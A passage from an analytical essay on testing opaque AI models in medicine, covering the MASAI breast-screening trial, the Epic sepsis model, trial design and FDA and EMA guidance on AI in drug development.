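The main example of such a test is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish breast-screening trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to either screening with AI or ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. They later excluded 19 women. An earlier report,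 *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), lists four screening sites in southwest Sweden.

In the AI group, a neural network called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. This resembles deferral, except that at least one radiologist read every examination. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

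The number of readings fell by 44.2%. Starting from two readings per woman, that leaves about 1.1, as one would expect if roughly one woman in ten had a score of 10. The other main results were:

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

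Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Reading most mammograms once instead of twice would normally lower detection, as in the British records that Dvijotham and colleagues studied, where one reader found fewer cancers than two. The software's score or its help with detection therefore probably made the Swedish radiologists better at finding cancers. The trial cannot separate the two effects, because the AI group had both.

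Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, so treating them does only harm. Detecting such tumours is called overdiagnosis. For this reason, the trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are often aggressive and are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled examination, or within two years of a woman's last one. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The Straits Times (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*) that researchers use this rate as a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which take a long time to evaluate.

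The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The investigators had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse, or non-inferior, if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they narrowly did. This is good evidence that the reduced workload did not cause many more missed cancers. It does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, because the rates imply about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and chance could easily produce that difference.

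The higher sensitivity is also less reassuring than it looks. The trial's figures fit this calculation:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. If all the extra cancers had been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be tumours that the next round of screening would have found, in which case earlier treatment might help. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

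### Changes in software, equipment and patients

Unlike a drug's molecule, software changes over time, as do the scanners and patients that supply its data. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared this version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian examinations. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 93.5% received a score of 10 from the newer version, compared with 87.1% from the older one. For interval cancers, the two versions were about equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

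Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send more scans with cancer to two radiologists, which is probably an improvement. But the comparison doesn't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. If the newer version also gave more healthy women a score of 10, the rule would save less work.

Updates may also make a product worse. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its maker added AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In roughly the next four years, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. These reports are unconfirmed and aren't designed to establish causes, and the number of operations may have grown. The current owner says there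 is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. A trial comparing the old software with the new could have given better evidence than the reports or the owner's statement.

A defender of London can reply that developers should treat a major update like a new drug and test it again. For smaller updates, they can run both versions on stored cases and have experts examine the patients whose care would change. The effects of drugs can change too. Antibiotics stop working as bacteria become resistant, and doctors can notice this without knowing the mechanism. This reply is reasonable, but it means that relying on trials takes more work, because a hospital that can't interpret a model has to keep comparing its predictions with outcomes for as long as it uses the model.

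If a developer updates the model halfway through a trial, the result is an average over two versions. Investigators can lock the version until the trial ends, though by then it may be obsolete. If they have to correct a dangerous fault, they can record the date of the change and analyse the periods before and after it separately, comparing patients in each period with the control patients from that period. Each comparison is still randomised, but it includes fewer people.

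### Harm to a minority of patients

A trial can show a benefit on average while some patients do worse. Suppose 10% of patients die under usual care. A model lowers this to 9% for 95 patients in every 100 but raises it to 15% for the other five, perhaps because they have a rare condition that the network misreads. Overall mortality falls from 10% to 9.3%, and the model looks like a success. In a trial of 10,000 people, about 250 in each group would have the rare condition. Even a planned analysis of this subgroup would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the harm.

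*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports a possible case of this. The trial randomised 6,030 patients with sudden kidney damage at six American hospitals, and doctors received an electronic alert for about half of them. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney damage, compared with 20.9% of the others. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. These two hospitals treated only 765 of the patients, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a similar hospital would be unwise to ignore it.

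The kidney alert followed a published rule based on creatinine, a routine blood test, so any doctor could check why it had appeared. This transparency did not prevent the extra deaths or explain them, which supports the reply that hidden subgroups are a problem for every treatment, including drugs and simple rules.

Still, opacity makes the problem worse. If the kidneys remove a drug from the body, its developers know to study patients with poor kidney function. Investigators testing a deep network have few such clues, so they have to guess which groups to examine, such as older patients, ethnic minorities or people whose images came from an unusual scanner. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density, which is reassuring about those characteristics but not about others.

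### Reasons owed to patients

Some critics argue that patients and doctors deserve reasons for a decision, however well the model works. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a conclusion, from a justification, which shows why the conclusion is a good one. A trial provides a general justification. A doctor can tell a woman that screening with AI missed no more cancers than a set margin allowed, but not why her own mammogram scored 3 out of 10.

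For screening, that may be enough for most people. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to value explanation over accuracy in health care than in other areas. A patient refused an intensive-care bed has a stronger claim to an explanation, because the refusal may rest on a mistake in her records that she could point out. A trial of the model would not detect such a mistake. The hospital could show her the data it used, correct any errors, run the model again and have a doctor review the refusal. She could then challenge the facts, but she still could not judge whether the model had weighed them sensibly.

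### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often adopt models without a trial. Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, offered a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals used it, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent check of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, where its AUROC was only 0.63. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

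About 7% of the patients had sepsis, or 70 in every 1,000. The model would have flagged about 180 of every 1,000 patients, including only 23 of the 70 with sepsis. Staff would have responded to 157 false alarms and still had to find the other 47 cases on their own.

This study shows that many hospitals had skipped silent running, which is cheaper than a trial. In silent running, a hospital applies the model to current patients but hides the output from staff, then compares the predictions with what happened. This can reveal broken data feeds, poor calibration and an unmanageable number of alerts before they affect anyone's care. The study did not measure whether the alerts helped or harmed anyone.

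Silent running also gives a cleaner measure of accuracy than studying a model already in use. When a model is in use, a warning may lead a doctor to give antibiotics early and prevent sepsis, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. In silent running, staff can't see the output, so it can't affect treatment. But this also means silent running can't show how staff would respond to the warnings, so a trial is still needed to establish benefit.

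### What to randomise

Investigators must first choose the comparison that answers their question. In *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, Hall (2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, in which software selected 1,315 women with clear mammograms but a high predicted risk of breast cancer. The researchers compared women who had an extra MRI scan with women who did not. Over 27 months, late detection (including interval cancers, larger invasive tumours and cancers that had spread to lymph nodes) occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with the scan and 26.1 per 1,000 without it.

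That is a large benefit from MRI, but every woman in the comparison had a high score from the software, so the trial did not test whether the software selects women better than another method would. The researchers compared their results with DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with very dense breasts. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the new trial and 4.1 in DENSE. The two trials took place in different populations, so the difference only suggests that the software selects better than breast density does. A direct test would randomly assign women to selection by software or by breast density, with the same number of scans for each group.

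The simplest way to test whether a model helps doctors is to randomise individual patients, but this risks contamination, in which the control group also receives some of the benefit. A doctor who sees sepsis warnings for half of her patients may start looking for the same signs in the other half. If the warnings lower the death rate from 10% to 8%, a trial without contamination needs about 3,200 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of the benefit reaches the control group, its death rate falls to 9%, so the trial underestimates the benefit by half and needs about 12,200 patients per group.

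Contamination usually makes a useful model look less useful. It can be more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial such as MASAI, because making the groups more alike also makes it easier to conclude that the new method is no worse.

Investigators can instead randomise doctors, which works if each patient has one doctor and colleagues don't pass on what they learn. On a ward where several doctors share patients, they may need to randomise whole hospitals. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The required number grows by this factor:

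1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. With 200 patients per hospital and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 3. The sepsis trial would then need 9,600 patients per group, or 48 hospitals per group. That is fewer patients than the contaminated trial needs, and its estimate is not diluted. If ρ were 0.02, the trial would need about 16,000 patients per group, and randomising patients might be more practical despite the contamination.

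In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the model and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Sánchez mentions one in acute stroke care. The design suits hospitals that insist on getting the model eventually, but patients treated with the model tend to come later in the trial than those treated without it, so the analysis has to allow for other improvements in care over the same period.

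### Reporting guidelines

Readers can judge these choices only if the investigators report them. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. Under this guideline, investigators should state which version of the software they used, how they selected and obtained its inputs, and how they handled inputs that were missing or of poor quality. They should also describe how people used the output to make decisions, what skills this required, and how they identified and analysed the software's errors. They should state whether others can obtain the software or its code, but the guideline does not call for an explanation of how the model reaches its predictions.

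DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients before a large trial. It puts more weight on safety, ease of use, how often users followed the advice, and any changes to the system during the study. Such a study can show, for example, that nurses dismiss most alerts because they appear at a bad moment, and developers can then fix the timing before thousands of patients join a trial. Both guidelines make flaws in a study's design easier to see, but they don't correct them.

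### Trials of devices on the American market

Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered prospective trials for 34 (2.5%) of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose primary endpoint was a patient-centred outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Nine of the 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis, so even devices with a trial often lack evidence about which patients they might harm.

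The counting method probably missed many trials. The researchers collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summaries of its decisions, and a trial that starts after a device reaches the market will usually not appear there. The review appears to have left out MASAI, for example, even though its introduction cites the trial's first report. MASAI's software has FDA authorisation, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes, but the review's table contains no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States, apart from one trial of unknown location.

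The numbers also depend on how trials and devices are classified. The table classes four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. A trial that recorded deaths only as a secondary outcome does not count among the three. An updated product may count as a new device, so a trial of one version can leave another version on the untested list. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* studied 69 devices for detection, diagnosis and triage and identified eight products that companies had improved and resubmitted under the same name. The total is also uncertain. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) gives 1,430 records through December 2025 and notes that the FDA does not consider its list comprehensive.

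An earlier count by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, described in Dermatology Times, found 148 devices with prospective validation and 22 with randomised trials. The figures of 34 and three are therefore better read as the evidence traceable in the FDA's own documents than as the number of devices with trials. But even if 30 devices instead of three had trials of patient-centred outcomes, they would make up only about 2% of the total, so the conclusion that few devices have shown a benefit to patients would still hold.

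Not every device needs a randomised trial. Software that reconstructs scans faster is justified if the images are as good as before, but a sepsis warning is useful only if it changes what staff do in ways that improve patients' outcomes.

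## What regulators ask of opaque models in drug trials

To sell a drug, a company must convince regulators that its evidence is sound, and some of that evidence may come from an opaque model. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. Neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) forbids opaque models. Both want more proof when an error could do more harm, but they differ on whether a company must justify using an opaque model.

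### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance, which means that it contains recommendations and no binding rules. It applies to models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not apply to models that search for new drugs or help with office work. The FDA recommends seven steps:

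1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's exact role and scope, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk, the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible in this role, with stricter tests for a higher risk.
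5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the role.

The agency illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some were at low risk, so the company now wants to use a model to identify such people from baseline characteristics and laboratory results and send them home. The question is which participants do not need monitoring in hospital, and the context of use is that the model's output alone determines the answer.

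Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence, and consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong answer would be. Model risk is high for Drug A. Influence is high because there is no other evidence, and consequence is high because someone could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment.

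In the FDA's other example, a model checks images of every vial of Drug B to see whether it contains the right amount of liquid. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

### Other evidence and the model's influence

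A company can reduce a model's influence by adding evidence, but this doesn't change the decision consequence, which the FDA defines by the question alone. Sending home a participant who is about to have a life-threatening reaction is equally dangerous whether a model, a doctor or a blood test made the mistake.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction to Drug A, and the model classes 600 people as low-risk, including 5 of the 50. The company could add a blood test four hours after the dose that detects 80% of coming reactions and wrongly flags 10% of other people. Or it could ask a doctor to approve each of the model's decisions. If she has no further information and overrules the model in 2% of cases, more or less at random, the results would be roughly:

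| Who decides | Sent home safely | Sent home and then has the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 595 | 5 |
| Model and blood test | 535 | 1 |
| Model and doctor's approval | 583 | 5 |

The blood test lowers the model's influence because it can provide evidence against the model's prediction. The doctor's approval adds almost no evidence, so the model's influence is still high by the FDA's definition. For example, the pathologists who review AIM-NASH's grades reject fewer than 2% of them for any one feature. The FDA partly addresses this problem by recommending that companies evaluate how the human and the model perform together when a human is in the loop. For Drug A, the company would have to count how many at-risk people the doctor sends home when using the model.

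The added evidence also has to suit the question. Measuring a sample of vials can show that a whole batch is underfilled. Similarly, if the company kept a random tenth of the low-risk participants in hospital, it might discover that the model misses more reactions than expected, but this would protect only the participants who stayed.

The FDA acknowledges that its grades depend on expertise and judgement. The draft sets no thresholds for low, medium or high influence, and a company could describe the doctor's approval as a safeguard that makes the risk medium. The agency strongly encourages companies to discuss the grade with it early. Each company can then find out how its own model would be graded, but outsiders cannot easily check whether similar models receive similar grades.

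### What the FDA wants to know about the model

The FDA recognises that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks companies to be transparent about their methods. A company should describe the model's inputs, design and parameters, the data and methods used to train it, and the source of its labels, and explain why it chose that type of model. The agency may ask for very little of this if the model is low-risk, but all of it and more if the risk is high.

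These disclosures remove secrecy, but a deep network may still be too complex for a reviewer to know why it classed a particular participant as low-risk. The FDA's list does not include explanations of individual predictions, so the main evidence for an opaque model is its performance in tests.

The test data should be independent of the data used to train and adjust the model. They could come from a different trial or health system. The company should justify any overlap, explain how well the test data match the intended use, and give a confidence interval for every performance measure.

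The confidence intervals matter a great deal for Drug A. If the model classes 300 test patients as low-risk and none of them has the reaction, the true rate among such patients could still be as high as about 1% (3/300). The imaginary model that sends home 5 people at risk in every 600 would have about an 8% chance of passing this test without a miss. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 low-risk patients, none of whom had the reaction, and few early trials are anywhere near that large.

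If the evidence falls short at the seventh step, the company can add other evidence to lower the model's influence, test the model more rigorously, train it on more data, add safeguards, or choose a different type of model. Otherwise it has to narrow the model's role or give it up.

In late July 2026, more than 18 months after publication, a US government database still listed the FDA guidance as a draft, so the FDA had made no official changes to its recommendations. In November, the FDA (2026) said a key priority was a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order.

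### The European conditions for black-box models

In its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle*, finalised in 2024, the European Medicines Agency prefers transparent models because they make it easier to treat people fairly, hold someone accountable and prevent bias. A black-box model may be acceptable if its developers show that transparent models are not accurate or robust enough.

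Taken literally, this condition is stricter than Rudin's proposal to ban opaque models for certain decisions when a transparent one performs equally well. A transparent model could be slightly less accurate than a network and still be satisfactory, and the company would then have no grounds for using the network. But the agency does not define satisfactory performance, so how strict the condition is in practice depends largely on how its assessors apply it.

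A company that uses a black-box model should explain the general rationale for it, supply details of its design, training and test results, and plan in advance how to monitor it and manage the risks of its opacity. The EMA also wants explanations whenever possible, including SHAP or LIME results for both the whole model and individual predictions. For images, the agency recommends saliency maps or similar methods to check that the model uses relevant parts of the image.

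The last recommendation relies too much on the maps. Some methods produce nearly the same map for a trained network as for a random one, so a map that highlights the lungs doesn't confirm that the network relied on them. The EMA presents explanations mainly as a way to review and monitor a model. They are better suited to this purpose because reviewers can look for faults across many patients.

### Frozen models and new data

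The EMA makes its strictest demands when an error could affect someone's safety, which it calls high patient risk, or when a model could substantially affect the agency's decision, which it calls high regulatory impact. A model that measures the primary endpoint of a late-stage trial, for example, could have high regulatory impact.

In late-stage trials, the company must describe the model in the statistical analysis plan and freeze it before anyone learns which treatment each participant received. The EMA does not accept models that keep learning during such a trial. To change the model, the company must consult regulators and amend the plan. If the company makes an unplanned change after opening the data, the agency treats the results as exploratory, and they cannot confirm that the drug works.

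Before a late-stage trial uses a model for something as important as the primary endpoint, developers should test it on data collected after they built it. Older data can give misleading results even when developers try to keep a test set separate, because the same patients may appear in two databases, or developers who know how past studies turned out may make choices that happen to fit those results. The agency singles out non-transparent models for late-stage trials as needing this test, which makes sense because nobody can read such a model to see whether it depends on leaked information.

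Developers can also use each test set only once. If the model fails, they need an entirely new set to test the improved version. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the model until it passed by luck. If they made 20 useless adjustments, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64%.

In Europe, regulators may ask for a model's full design, development records and training data if it carries high patient risk or high regulatory impact and the EMA has not already qualified it for that use. A drug company that licenses a commercial model may not have these if the model's maker keeps them secret. The EMA therefore expects the maker to supply the details through the qualification procedure, as the maker of AIM-NASH did.

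### Drug A under both approaches

Drug A shows how the two agencies' expectations differ in practice. A model used to decide who leaves hospital carries high patient risk under the EMA's definition and high model risk under the FDA's.

| Issue | FDA draft | EMA reflection paper |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of an opaque model | Give reasons for the approach | Show that transparent models are unsatisfactory |
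| Explanations of predictions | Not on the list | SHAP or LIME whenever possible |
| Test data | Independent, such as another trial | Newly collected |
| Human review | Test the human and the model together | Plan for failures, especially if no human reviews the outputs |

The requirements in the first row could determine which model the company uses. The model's inputs are baseline characteristics and laboratory results, and on such data a well-built additive model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one. The company would therefore probably struggle to justify a deep network in Europe, but in the United States a reasonable rationale and good test results might satisfy the FDA. The European condition seems right here because a doctor who could read the model might notice that it does not account for a participant's earlier reaction to a similar drug and keep that person in hospital.

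For the European test, the company could freeze the model and run it in one more trial without acting on its predictions, keeping everyone for 24 hours. It would then count the reactions among people the model would have sent home. This delays any savings from shorter stays, but the model's errors put nobody at risk while the company finds out how often they occur. The FDA would accept independent data from a completed trial, which is faster but gives less protection against leaks.

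The EMA's preference for transparent models is harder to justify when a prognostic score is used only to adjust the analysis. In its 2022 opinion, the agency accepted that the validity of such an adjustment does not depend on the choice of model.

In January 2026 the two agencies published ten *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. The FDA says developers "can consider" these principles, so they do not bind companies or replace either agency's own document.

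### The FDA's pilot for early trials

In April 2026, the FDA asked for advice on a programme to test AI in early-phase trials, where companies choose doses and look for side effects in small numbers of people. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) states that the agency will apply the considerations in its 2025 draft. The draft therefore already has practical influence, although marked "Not for Implementation".

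The FDA asked how to measure whether a system is explainable to different groups of people, and whether any measure would work for both companies' own models and proprietary ones. It also asked how to judge the quality of decisions, for instance by comparing AI-supported decisions with traditional ones. Agreement between the two would be a poor measure of quality, because a model that always agrees with the traditional decision adds nothing. When they disagree, only later results can show which was right.

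*FDA's AI In Early Phase Clinical Trials RFI*, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, predicts that the measures the FDA chooses for the pilot could become a template for what it expects of other trials. The firm also expects the agency to look at how companies manage a model over time, as well as how accurate it is.

The FDA (2026) extended its 29 May deadline for comments. Almost 240 responses had arrived by 1 July, according to *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026). BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, complained that it could not tell whether the main aim was to promote AI or to let the FDA see trial data in real time. This criticism is fair because the FDA (2026) described the programme in its press release as a pilot for real-time trials and announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen had begun two such trials, but its request for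 comments does not mention real-time trials.

BIO also asked how the FDA would distinguish a model that supports a human decision from one that decides alone, and warned that opaque algorithms and unclear criteria for success could discourage companies from taking part. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy considered the proposed three to six months too short. One of the FDA's own questions supports this objection, because the agency asked how to measure whether better early decisions reduce failures in late-stage trials, and those failures may not occur until years after the pilot ends.

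PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, wanted the FDA to hold its own AI to the standards it sets for industry. It wanted the agency to document the credibility of any AI it used in the pilot, control changes to the system, and have a person review the output before it influenced a decision. The FDA already has a language model called Elsa that helps staff write and summarise reports.

The FDA had planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August, but by late July commissioner Marty Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh had left. Kelly Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas still calls AI a top priority, though this doesn't answer the commenters' questions. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as a contact for the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads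 the agency's work on AI.

The FDA's device centre is developing a separate approach for medical devices that use generative AI. In August it proposed grading their risk on two scales, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. One scale is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which is similar to decision consequence. The other is how independently the device acts, from offering information to taking clinical action by itself. Independence is easier to observe than influence, but grading by it could understate the risk of a device that gives persuasive advice. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model that only gave advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points.

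### Human oversight in law

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it.

The Act exempts AI that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A network built only to analyse a company's own trials would have a good claim to this exemption, but a commercial product that also guides ordinary patients' care would not. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that lawmakers had postponed the high-risk duties, including oversight, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

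*Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes review by a qualified person as the legal backstop for evidence produced by AI, and adds that this person must be able to assess the output independently. With an opaque model, reviewers can do this only if they have other evidence, such as the original X-ray or a blood test. A doctor who sees only the words "low risk" cannot independently assess that result, however qualified she is.

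Awareness of automation bias is not enough either, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed a course on AI and still did worse with flawed advice. Investigators can test whether oversight works by adding outputs they know are wrong to the cases reviewers check, and counting how many of these the reviewers reject. They would have to use stored cases, so that no participant's care depended on the result.
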